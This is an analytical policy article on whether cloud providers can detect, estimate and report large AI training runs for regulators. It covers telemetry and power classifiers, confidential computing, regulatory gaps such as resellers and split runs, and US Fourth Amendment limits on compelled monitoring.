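Peak speed also depends on the number format. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. At 40% utilisation, a customer who trained entirely with 8-bit numbers would pass 10^25 FLOP in about 14 days, rather than 29 with 16-bit numbers, for the same daily bill.

Heim and colleagues describe two ways to make the estimate. A "theoretical" estimate uses the bill and an assumed utilisation. An "empirical" one replaces the assumption with hardware measurements, such as how busy the chips were or how much data moved through their memory. Providers must choose those measurements carefully, because the standard utilisation reading on an Nvidia chip gives only the share of time in which the chip was doing anything, so it can read 100% while the chip performs at 40% of its peak speed.

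A tamper-resistant counter on the chip would be a better way to count a workload's operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that H100s already contain operation counters, but that their designers meant them for debugging and made them accessible through the chip's firmware. According to the paper, a counter suitable for regulators still needs research. It cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough chips have one.

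Each method gives only an upper limit on the computing used for any single model, since the customer may have divided the total among several jobs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how an upper limit can also help show that a customer complied. The operator of a data centre accounts for as many chip-hours as it can, then argues that too few remain for a violation. Suppose a customer has 10,000 chips for 60 days and can show that it used them to serve a chatbot for 40 of those days. At 40% utilisation, the other 20 days allow about 0.69 × 10^25 FLOP. That is too little to train a model past 10^25 FLOP, though the customer could have done part of a larger run with another provider.

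### Networks and power

Chips that train one large model have to exchange results constantly, so the customer needs fast links between them. Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to show tens of thousands of chips in fairly constant use, regular patterns of traffic among them, and little traffic with the internet. Serving a model involves a steady flow of requests from outside and answers back. In six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024, commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that they often collected such information already, to make their services run better.

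A provider could also use the network to prevent large-scale training rather than detect it. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything else. The slow links can carry text to and from users, but not the much larger volume of data the groups would need to exchange to train a model together efficiently. They had treaties between states in mind, but a cloud provider could offer the same arrangement to a customer who says it only serves models. This could be hard to sell, because many customers want to use the same chips for both training and serving.

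Power draw can reveal training because the chips alternate between computing at high power and exchanging results at lower power, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for finding this cycle in the power supply of a whole data centre, even when the cycle's pace drifts. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs and raised false alarms in 1% of cases.

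Those results come entirely from simulated data. The simulation also gave one workload 90% of the peak power for AI jobs, whereas a cloud provider may have dozens of customers behind the same meter. Their power cycles would mix, and the provider could not tell which customer produced which cycle, so it would need meters closer to each customer's machines. Kimpson and colleagues also acknowledge that the meter detects any regular cycle, whether or not it comes from training, so other equipment with a similar cycle will also trigger it.

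### Readings from the chips

Telemetry, the routine readings from the hardware itself, gives a more detailed view, but how easily a provider can use it depends on the form of the rental. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) points out that low-level readings are hard to attribute to any one customer when several share chips through virtualisation (software that divides one physical machine into several apparent ones). A customer that rents a whole machine may control the operating system through which software normally collects the readings. The provider would then need another way to get them, such as the server's separate management hardware.

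A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to categorize new ones, can infer from such readings what kind of job is running. Earlier classifiers identified AI workloads with about 95% accuracy, but Heim and colleagues doubted that this was good enough. The researchers who built those classifiers had mostly run the workloads themselves, on a small range of hardware, and real customers' workloads are more varied. Heim and colleagues also thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake could lead to a report to a regulator.

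Two studies from 2026 improved on that figure. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training and 352 were serving. The other 185 included scientific computing, video processing, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips. They took nine readings from each chip once a second, covering power, temperature, two clock speeds, memory use and the flow of data in and out. None of these readings exposes the customer's code or data.

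Their classifier first decides whether a job is AI, and then whether it is training. It looks at how the readings change within short windows of time, because a snapshot is not enough to tell training from serving. In a separate test on an H100, Rahman and Tajdari found that 101 of 286 serving set-ups had the same ratio of calculation to memory traffic as training. Readings taken over time differ more, partly because after the model processes some text in training, the software works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust the weights. This step takes about twice as much computation as processing the text.

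The classifier correctly labeled 98.2% of 30-second windows from runs it had not learned from. It detected 98.9% of the windows of AI training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. After learning from eight chip models, it was more than 99% accurate on undisguised workloads run on a ninth.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used only one signal and measured it far more often. They clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces at ten million readings a second. The traces covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, serving and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time. Weight updates were especially recognisable because the chip then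 spends its time moving data rather than calculating, which changes the pattern of current it draws.

Gargiulo and Kulp designed their probe for an inspector who distrusts the owner of the machines, since software under the owner's control could report false telemetry. A cloud provider monitoring its customers trusts its own meters, so it has less need for the probe. The probe matters more when the provider is also the developer, or when a regulator wants to check the provider.

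Both studies tested workloads much smaller than those regulators care about. Rahman and Tajdari used single machines with up to eight chips and trained models of up to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They did not test multi-user serving, which is how commercial chatbots run and makes up much of what a cloud classifier would have to avoid flagging. Gargiulo and Kulp used models with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters, and their serving runs processed prompts without generating answers. Both studies found that deliberately disguising workloads lowers accuracy, to below half in the hardest cases.

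Training may be easier for a provider to detect when it runs on more chips. Rahman and Tajdari found training across several chips easier to recognise than training on one, because the chips have to communicate. They expect the same of larger clusters, which is plausible, but they have not tested it.

### Why most alerts could be wrong

A classifier with few errors can still produce mostly false alerts if training is rare. Suppose a cloud provider has 10,000 rentals, of which 100 are training runs, and that the error rates of Rahman and Tajdari apply to each rental as a whole. The classifier correctly flags 98.9% of the training runs, or about 99, but also wrongly flags 3.06% of the other 9,900 rentals, or about 303.

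| | Flagged as training | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Training | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Other work | 303 | 9,597 | 9,900 |
| All rentals | 402 | 9,598 | 10,000 |

Only about a quarter of the 402 alerts are correct. In the study, more than 97% of the windows that the same classifier flagged were training. The share is lower here because 1% of the rentals in this example are training, compared with 62% of the runs in the study.

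The provider would have to reduce the false-positive rate from 3.06% to about 1% for half of the alerts to be correct, and to about 0.11% for nine in ten to be correct. It can lower the rate by raising the confidence level at which the classifier flags a job, though the classifier then misses more training. Rahman and Tajdari expect commercial providers to prefer this approach.

The example also treats a rental as a single window. A 30-day rental contains 86,400 windows of 30 seconds on every chip. If one flagged window were enough for an alert, the provider would flag almost every customer. If an alert required most windows over several days to look like training, brief errors would matter much less, though a serving job that consistently resembles training would still trigger one. The error rate for whole rentals could therefore be much lower or much higher than 3.06%, and neither study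 measured it.

A provider can also compare a job with what the customer said it would run. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200, using 23.4 hours of recordings. Kimpson recorded the current that the chip drew during declared work, which consisted of serving and idling, then had software flag anything that looked different. This method needs no examples of training. The software raised an alarm only if three of five consecutive windows looked different, and it detected all 188 scored episodes of undeclared training, usually within a few seconds.

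It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that rate held, a provider monitoring 10,000 chips separately would receive more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The provider would therefore have to combine evidence from many chips before acting.

This approach also depends on a complete record of the declared work. When Kimpson left idling out of the record, the software was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which makes the mistake easy to notice. But after another error in setting up the record, the software missed all 188 episodes without raising any alarm on declared work. He suggests occasionally testing the software with work known to be training, which a cloud provider could do on its own machines.

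### From an alert to a suspected breach

A correct alert shows only that a customer is training a model, which is legal. Most of the 99 correct alerts in the example could come from customers adapting small models for their own use. To find an unregistered workload, a provider would also have to estimate the workload's total FLOP and check the register.

It makes sense to estimate each rental's compute first and run the classifier only on those large enough to reach 10^25 FLOP. Suppose only 60 of the 10,000 rentals are that large, and 20 of those are training runs. The classifier would flag all 20, give or take one, and about one of the other 40. Even with the same error rates, about 20 of 21 alerts would then be correct, because a third of the rentals it examines are training runs instead of 1%.

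Next, the provider checks whether the 21 customers have given notice. Public lists will rarely settle this, so it would have to ask each customer for a copy of its notice, or ask the European Commission. If 15 of the 20 developers can show that they have given notice, six customers remain, five that are training a model and one false alarm. This check cannot remove the false alarm, because a customer that is not training a model has nothing to register, so false alarms make up a larger share of the remaining customers as more developers comply.

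The five real training runs may still be lawful, for instance because the deadline for notice has not passed. But an authority could investigate a list of six customers with an estimate of how much computing each has used, unlike 402 alerts with no further information.

A register check also helps only if the provider counts the right computing hours. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, software scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Producing the answers can take up much of the computing, and from outside it resembles serving a model to users. New York's law counts reinforcement learning towards its threshold, so a provider that added up only the hours labelled as training could wrongly place a developer below it. Neither of the two 2026 studies lists reinforcement learning of language models among its training runs. Until somebody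 tests classifiers on it, a provider would be safer using the customer's total hours as an upper limit and asking the customer about those not labelled as training.

### What stays inside the workload

The signals described so far answer questions about the type and size of a job, but not about what is in it.

| Question | Answer without code or data | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How much computing did the customer have? | Yes | Bill |
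| How much computation did it perform? | Roughly | Bill, chip readings |
| Was it training or serving? | Probably | Network, power, telemetry |
| Did it train one large model or several small ones? | Sometimes | Traffic between machines |
| Which data did it train on? | No | Code and data |
| Did it run a required safety test? | No | Code and data |
| Which model is it serving? | No | Code and data |

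Executive Order 14110 had special reporting requirements for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. A provider could have estimated the size of such a training job, but could not have reliably told from the hours used and the power draw whether the data was DNA or English text, because training software turns both into numbers. Safety tests are hard to recognise for a similar reason. Many involve asking a finished model questions and scoring its answers, so the chips do much the same work as when they serve users.

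In an ordinary rental, policy rather than technology usually stops a provider from inspecting a customer's workload. Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that someone with enough control over the host machine can read a customer's prompts and weights in the machine's memory. Heim and colleagues found that providers promise not to look at customer data without permission, except to keep their systems working or when the law compels them. They rejected a general requirement to give providers direct access to code and data as unacceptable.

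Outside signals and content are also less separate than they appear in the table. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks that used physical signals to recover the design and weights of neural networks, and others that reconstructed users' text from traces of how a model processed it. Nine readings a second are unlikely to reveal that much, but a probe that takes ten million a second might. That possibility complicates any legal rule that treats content and metadata differently.

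### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing is hardware protection that keeps a customer's code and data hidden even from the cloud provider. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists Microsoft's Azure Confidential VMs and Google Cloud Confidential Computing among the products that offer it. On the combination of Intel processors and Nvidia B200 chips that Asad and Grunseid tested, it works like this:

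1. The customer's software starts in memory that the processor encrypts. The provider's own software never holds the keys.
2. The processor records a fingerprint of the software that it has loaded and signs it with a key that outsiders can trace to the manufacturer. The AI chip issues a similar report about itself. This process is called remote attestation.
3. The customer, or someone acting for it, checks both reports. The AI chip releases the keys for the session only if they are valid.
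4. Code, weights and users' questions then travel in encrypted form between the processor and the AI chips, and from one AI chip to another.

This prevents the provider from reading the customer's memory, even under a court order. It also removes some of the more detailed technical signals, because Nvidia's tools for profiling individual operations turn off in this mode. But the provider still knows who rented how many chips and for how long, which is what it needs for compute accounting.

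A provider can also still measure power when a customer uses confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid found that energy use did not change, or fell slightly because the chips spent more time waiting. That suggests power-based classification could still work, though power use may follow a different pattern from second to second even if total energy is the same, and neither classification study reports a test in confidential mode. A provider that never inspected content would therefore lose little of its ability to estimate a job's type and size.

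Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai and so have an interest in the technology, found that the protection reduced speed by about 1% to 3% in well-configured serving and by 10% to 13% in training on eight chips. A 10% loss would add about $1.4 million to a $14 million training run. The loss across thousands of chips is uncertain, because they did not test more than one machine. They also measured only speed and assumed the system was secure.

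### Proving facts without revealing data

The same hardware might let a customer prove some of what a provider cannot see. Microsoft already offers a limited version of this for serving models. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's confidential service publishes a policy that specifies the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the standing instructions it receives. An outsider can then check that the service is running those versions without seeing the model's weights.

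PAL*M (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to training and testing. Its prototype runs a task inside the protected area and takes fingerprints of the data, the model, the program and the result, which the processor signs together. A developer could use this to show a regulator that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, while keeping the model secret. On one H100, common tasks took less than 11% longer with the prototype than in ordinary confidential mode.

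Suppose a law required every developer to run a certain safety test before serving a large model. The regulator would publish the fingerprint of the approved test, and the developer would run that test in the protected area and send the signed result to the cloud provider. The provider would check the signature and confirm that the tested model has the same fingerprint as the model the customer wants to serve. It would not need to understand the test or see any answers. If the result were missing, the provider could report that as a fact.

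A proof of this kind can establish that a developer used one dataset in one training run, but not that the developer never trained the model further somewhere else. A matching fingerprint also shows only that two files are identical. Chantasantitam and colleagues would have a trusted authority decide whether a dataset is lawful or a test is adequate, and supply the fingerprints of those that are acceptable. A provider cannot obtain the proof from a customer that declines to take part, unless a law or the contract makes the proof a condition of service.

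The design by Chantasantitam and colleagues also does not aim to protect against physical attacks on the hardware. This gap is important because the cloud provider has physical access to the machines. A regulator would have the most reason to worry when the provider has invested in the developer and would benefit from a false result. Research described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* tries to narrow the gap by adding evidence that the software is running on a specific, registered machine in a secured data centre.

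## Workloads that a cloud duty would not reach

A cloud provider can count the chips it rents out, but not the chips a developer owns or rents from someone else. The reach of a reporting duty on cloud providers therefore depends on how much large-scale AI work runs on hardware rented from an independent firm.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimates this for five leading developers in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The estimates cover all the developers' research, training and serving. They are in H100-equivalents, a unit that counts each chip as a number of H100s based on its peak speed on 8-bit numbers.

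| Developer | Computing power used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Share of the five | Main owner of the chips |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28% | Cloud providers |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 26% | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19% | Cloud providers |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16% | Meta, its parent |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10% | The developer itself |

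OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and together they account for about 48% of the total, so the premise holds for roughly half of these developers' computing. The estimates are uncertain. Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from about 1 million to 2.5 million, and that range alone would put the rented share anywhere from 53% to 41%.

The largest sites better fit the premise that a provider hosts other companies' workloads. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts New Carlisle first, at about 1,037 megawatts (MW), followed by Colossus 2 at 946 MW and Stargate Abilene at 824 MW. According to Epoch AI's list of owners and users, Anthropic uses New Carlisle, which Amazon owns, and OpenAI uses Abilene, which Oracle owns. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with outside customers.

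These five developers are also the easiest for a regulator to find. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that most AI computing power probably goes to other users, and an unknown developer is more likely to be among them. Such developers may well rent computing power, since few small firms can afford a data centre, but Epoch AI's figures do not show how many do.

### Developers that own their data centres

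Meta has no cloud business and runs most of its AI work on its own chips, although it also rents some from Google and CoreWeave, a cloud provider that specialises in AI. Epoch AI lists Meta as both owner and user of its Prometheus data centre, which had about 760,000 H100-equivalents in late May 2026. If the whole site performed like that many H100s at 40% utilisation, it could carry out 10^25 FLOP in about nine hours, and no other firm would have a billing record of the work.

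Meta would still have to notify the European Commission of a model above the EU threshold that it planned to sell there, but the Commission would have no second set of records to compare with the notice.

Most proposals for closing this gap start with the chips. Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. They prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies make advanced chips and a hidden building can be hard to find. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a global register of computing power and records of who has owned each chip.

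Epoch AI's experience supports Scher and Thiergart on this point. It looks for data centers using satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and warns that sites below 100 MW are harder to find. If each H100 and its share of the server use 1.4 kilowatts, 100 MW would power about 70,000 H100s, seven times as many as a developer needs to pass 10^25 FLOP in a month.

A chip seller, by contrast, knows where it has shipped a large order. US export officials have already used sellers this way, telling exporters in May 2025 to look more closely at data centres above 10 MW, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). But a sale shows only where the chips went. To learn what an owner does with them, a regulator would need the owner's activity records and a way to check those records.

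### Cloud providers that train their own models

Google rents computing power to outside customers and trains some of the world's leading models itself. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, it holds around 25% of AI computing power sold since 2022. About three quarters of that comes from chips Google designs for itself, so a rule that relied on independent chip sellers would also work less well for Google.

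Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes how Google divides its chips among Google DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers. Google does not publish the proportions, which is one reason the estimate for Google DeepMind has a wide range. Microsoft and Amazon also have divisions that build models, though Epoch AI thinks these divisions use much less computing than Google's or Meta's.

A law that required reports on "customers" might miss all this work, because a company's own laboratory is not ordinarily its customer. Heim and colleagues say the rules should cover in-house use as well. A law could do this by treating the laboratory as a customer. Google would then count its own training runs by the same method it used for everyone else's, and file the same reports.

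The weakness is that Google would be reporting on itself. Investment ties between cloud providers and developers create a milder version of the same problem. Scher and Thiergart describe a possible check in which the data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, and a verifier reruns parts of the declared work to see whether the register is right. The rerun has to happen in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the developer's secrets, which Scher and Thiergart consider difficult to arrange between rival states. It should be easier between a company and its own regulator, though the company would still have to hand over some of its most valuable code and data.

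A developer can quickly become a cloud provider as well. At the end of 2025, SpaceXAI was mainly a developer with its own data centres. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX has since begun renting capacity to Anthropic and Google. If the duty covered only customers' workloads, SpaceX would have to monitor these two competitors, but nobody would monitor SpaceXAI.

### Resellers

Some cloud providers rent computing power from other providers and then rent it to their own customers. Epoch AI says that Microsoft does this with capacity from "neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in AI chips. For example, its data lists CoreWeave as the owner of the Helios data centre and Microsoft as the user. CoreWeave knows how many chips Microsoft has rented, but it may not know whether Microsoft uses them itself or which customers do.

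Suppose a reseller rents 20,000 H100s from a data centre's owner. At 40% utilisation, the chips together would reach the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks, so the owner would have reason to ask questions. But if the reseller divided the chips equally among 40 unrelated customers, each would need about 19 months to reach the threshold. If one customer took half the chips, it would need only 29 days. The owner's bill to the reseller would be the same in both cases, so the owner could not use it to tell them apart.

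The owner might be able to use the traffic between machines to tell them apart, but it would lack the customer's name. The reseller has the name and the contract but may lack the detailed hardware readings. If a duty applied only to owners or only to resellers, the party it covered would have only part of the evidence.

Under the November 2026 export rule, chip sellers are expected to check both the data centre and its customers, which National Law Review describes as "two layers deep". A reseller adds a third layer.

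A workload duty could instead require every reseller to report how many chips each large customer has and for how long. It would make sense for resellers to report to the authority rather than to the data centre's owner, because the owner often competes with them for the same customers.

### Countries without the duty

A duty in one country does not cover providers elsewhere unless the law applies to their foreign operations. Most of the large sites that Epoch AI tracks are in the United States, but some very large ones are in other countries. Epoch AI estimates that DayOne's data centre at Nusajaya, in Malaysia, had about 280,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026, enough to perform 10^25 FLOP in roughly a day at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI lists no owner or user for it.

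A US duty that also applied to American providers' operations abroad would cover a large part of the market, but not a Malaysian provider. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the AI computing power in Epoch AI's data at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though that 71% includes Meta's chips and everything the others use in-house.

The European Union has few providers of this size, but it controls access to its market. It could require developers that sell large models in Europe to produce their cloud providers' usage records, wherever the training took place. This would help the Commission check developers that come forward, but would do little to reveal those that don't.

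*What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* examines nine areas of AI policy and finds strong benefits in international rules for compute providers. One factor it considers is regulatory arbitrage, in which firms move an activity to a place with looser rules. Some bank depositors did this when they moved money to havens that tax-reporting agreements had left out. Countries with cheap power and a growing data-centre industry have an obvious reason not to be the first to adopt such rules.

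Some governments are asking data centres for more information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The Malaysian government could use those figures to identify large sites, including those that companies own and use themselves, but not to find out which customer was training a model. The US Commerce Department has threatened trade measures, including import restrictions, against countries that tolerate evasion of its export rules. If the United States required cloud providers to report workloads at home, the department could in principle apply similar pressure over workload reports abroad.

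### One training run, two providers

Even if every provider has the same duty, each sees only its own part of a customer's work. Suppose a developer carries out one training run with two providers, and each provider correctly counts 6 × 10^24 FLOP:

6 × 10^24 + 6 × 10^24 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

A training run split evenly between two cloud providers can pass the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP without either provider hosting that much compute. Egan and Heim's warning at 50% of the threshold would alert both. Each might then ask the customer about its usage and be told, truthfully, that the work in that provider's data centres was below the threshold.

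A developer can end up in this position without hiding anything. OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google, because one provider may not have enough chips available. The same gap appears when a developer does half the work on its own hardware and rents capacity for the rest.

Dividing work deliberately to avoid a rule is what Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call "compute structuring". The name comes from finance, where people divide large payments to avoid reports to the authorities. Their solution is to pool the providers' records:

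1. Each provider sorts its customers' jobs into "training", "potentially training" and "non-training". It uses the customer's own declaration and three measurements: total operations, operations per second and the speed of the links between machines.
2. The provider reports large jobs in the first two groups to a central body, under a customer identifier that need not be a legal name.
3. The body adds together one customer's successive jobs. It also adds jobs that run at the same time if they exchange enough data to be parts of a single run.
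4. It marks the customer for inspection if the total passes the legal threshold, or if the jobs together are fast enough to train a leading model within a few years.

In the example, the central body would add the two reports and get 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. This works only if both providers recognise the customer as the same company, so identity checks must extend to subsidiaries and owners. Seferis and Fist also assume that fewer than ten providers can support the largest training runs, that all of these providers keep the necessary measurements, and that they will share the data. Seferis and Fist regard sharing as mainly a political problem, since the United States, the EU and China would have to cooperate.

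The plan depends most on the first step, which counts a job as "potentially training" if any one of the three measurements is above its limit. For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 FLOP on total operations, low enough to catch the pieces of a larger run. The same proportion of the EU threshold would be 10^23 FLOP, which 100 H100s would reach in 29 days whether or not they were training a model. A company that only served a popular chatbot on 10,000 H100s could reach 10^25 FLOP in a month and be marked for inspection.

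Seferis and Fist accept these false alarms because they think missing a dangerous run would be worse, and because few companies can afford training on that scale. The second reason is much weaker at 100 chips. Better classification would reduce alarms, but they acknowledge that public records of cloud workloads do not represent the training of leading models. Classifiers that other researchers tested in 2026 do better, though again only on small systems.

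Their conclusion that detection is "likely feasible" also rests on reasoning about how the method should behave. They did not test it on providers' records, real or simulated. They concede that it could fail if developers learned to train a leading model in parts that exchange almost no data, but they thought this unlikely to work at the largest scale, based on experiments with models of up to 1 billion parameters. Rahman's later finding that distributed training has become more practical weakens that judgement, and a central body might have to add up all of a customer's large jobs, whether or not the jobs exchange data. That would give it still more lawful customers to investigate.

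### When less training buys the same ability

In all these cases, the provider cannot see that a run has passed the threshold. Even a provider with complete records could miss a dangerous model if its training never came near the threshold.

Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. If that continued, a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train today would require much less within a few years:

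| Years from now | FLOP for the same ability | H100s needed to finish in 29 days |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3,300 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1,100 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 370 |

At $2 per chip-hour, the job would cost about half a million dollars after three years, instead of $14 million. A provider that examined only rentals large enough to reach 10^25 FLOP would have no reason to look at it.

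Developers can also get better results from a finished model by using more computing power each time they run it. In their position paper on capability gains that do not come from the base model, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe a 4-billion-parameter model that matched larger reasoning models, including one of OpenAI's, after researchers made it repeatedly combine its own draft answers. They also cite a DeepSeek model that beat a generally stronger Google model on several tests by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. A threshold that counts only training FLOP would not register either gain, or the tools and software that users build around a model to let it carry out longer tasks.

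Goemans and colleagues acknowledge, however, that many of the most impressive systems of this kind use a leading model or something close to one, so the base model still limits what users can achieve. Extra computing also compensates for a smaller model only up to a point. They respond that the models anyone can obtain keep improving, so more people could do serious harm even if the most capable models stay ahead. That seems right, but it supports adding rules on how people run models and does little to weaken the case for monitoring large training runs.

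A cloud provider could also monitor serving. Goemans and colleagues think the most promising approach would combine several signals, such as a sudden rise in computing use and an automated warning about what a customer is asking the model to do. The warning would require some access to content.

The usual reply to falling training costs is that governments can change the threshold. Article 51(3) of the AI Act allows the Commission to do so without new legislation, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the Act contains no formula for the adjustment. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests basing the new threshold on ability tests. If a model reached a known level of ability with less computing than before, experts could lower the threshold to match.

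*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP, rather than lower it, and to review it periodically. The computing used to train leading models has been doubling about every six months, and at that rate a developer goes from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in 20 months. Raising the threshold would be sensible if the purpose is to single out the few most advanced models, but the threshold has to fall as methods improve if the purpose is to catch every model above a fixed level of danger.

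Cloud providers could easily apply a lower compute threshold, but it would greatly increase their work. At 10^24 FLOP, they would have to examine customers that used 1,000 H100s for a month, including many that only served models or ran scientific software.

Legislators can also combine computing with other criteria, as New York does with a developer's revenue. A regulator could add a model's test results or its number of users, which would cover capable models that took little computing to train. But a cloud provider usually can't see any of this information. The better the criteria identify dangerous models, the more the provider would need the developer or the regulator to tell it which customers to report.

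## Legal limits on compelled monitoring and reporting

A government could probably require cloud providers to identify large customers, keep records of their use and report specified facts about it. Requiring them to search for violations is legally harder, and requiring them to open encrypted data is harder still.

| Duty | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Yes | Yes, within data-protection law |
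| Keep usage records | Yes | Yes, if the law limits them to what is needed |
| Report what the cloud provider already knows | Yes, if Congress permits the disclosure and the report covers specified facts | Yes, if EU or national law defines the report |
| Scan for violations | Probably, for usage totals; probably not, for code and data without a warrant | Only if the check is targeted |
| Open encrypted data | Probably not as a general duty | Probably not as a general duty |

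Courts do not appear to have ruled on whether cloud providers can be required to monitor and report customers' AI workloads, so the conclusions in this section are predictions based on cases about banks, hotels, telephones and email.

### The argument from bank records

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable government searches and seizures, and officials usually need a judge's warrant to search private papers. The argument for compelling cloud providers to monitor and report starts from two Supreme Court decisions of the 1970s that let the government obtain bank records without a warrant.

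In California Bankers Association v. Shultz (1974), the US Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and its regulations, which required banks to record customers' identities, keep copies of cheques and report cash transactions above $10,000. The Court reasoned that keeping records was not itself a search, because the government could see them only after a further legal step such as a subpoena. It rejected the banks' objection to the reports because the banks had taken part in the transactions and businesses have no unlimited right to keep their affairs secret. The Court did not decide whether depositors could object to the cash reports, because the depositors who sued had not claimed to have made a reportable transaction.

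In United States v. Miller (1976), federal agents investigating an illegal whiskey distillery had used subpoenas to get a man's cheques and deposit slips from his banks. He objected, but the Supreme Court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in information he had voluntarily given to the banks. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine.

A start-up that rents 10,000 H100s gives the cloud provider its name, its payment details and the number of chips it wants, and the provider counts chip-hours to calculate the bill. If the two bank cases apply, the start-up cannot object when the provider gives this information to the government, and the provider cannot object to a law requiring it to do so.

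But the majority in Shultz was narrower than this suggests. Justice Lewis Powell, joined by Justice Harry Blackmun, warned that a significant extension of the reporting requirements would raise difficult constitutional questions. Without them, only four justices would have voted to uphold the law. Neither case involved an order to examine customers' conduct for signs of crime.

### What a customer can keep private

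In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Court declined to apply the third-party doctrine to 127 days of phone location records that investigators had obtained from Carpenter's phone company. The majority reasoned that the records gave a detailed account of his movements, and that he had not really chosen to share them, because a phone sends its location automatically and people can hardly live without one.

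The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended that protection to much shorter periods. Police had asked Google for data on every phone within 150 metres of a robbed credit union around the time of the crime, then for two hours of data on a smaller group. The Court held that this was a search and sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, derive a two-part test from the decision. Data that a company holds keep their Fourth Amendment protection if they are highly sensitive and the customer did not share them for the company's own use. Mondaq's *The Fourth Amendment Moves To The Cloud* reads the decision more broadly. It says the Court's reasoning could protect other cloud data that a user "reasonably views as his own", and notes that the justices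 disagreed about how far that reasoning extends.

A bill for chip-hours fails both parts of the test because the provider needs the information to get paid and a count of chips reveals little about anyone's private life. Training data and code are at the other extreme, because the customer uploads them for a machine to process and does not want the provider to read them. ABC News' *Supreme Court limits use of 'geofence warrants' amid cellphone data privacy concerns* (2026) reports that Justice Elena Kagan compared location data to emails, photographs and documents, which suggests she regards private files as protected.

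The law's treatment of telemetry is less clear. Customers do not share power readings so that the provider can study them, but a few readings a second reveal little beyond the type of job. The closest precedent is Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville (2018), about a city-owned utility that recorded households' electricity use every 15 minutes. A federal appeals court held that this was a search because the readings could reveal what people did at home, but that it was reasonable, partly because the city was not collecting evidence for prosecutions. A company training a model in someone else's data centre has a much weaker privacy claim than a family at home. But a law that made cloud providers analyse telemetry to catch offenders would lack one of the features that made Naperville's programme reasonable.

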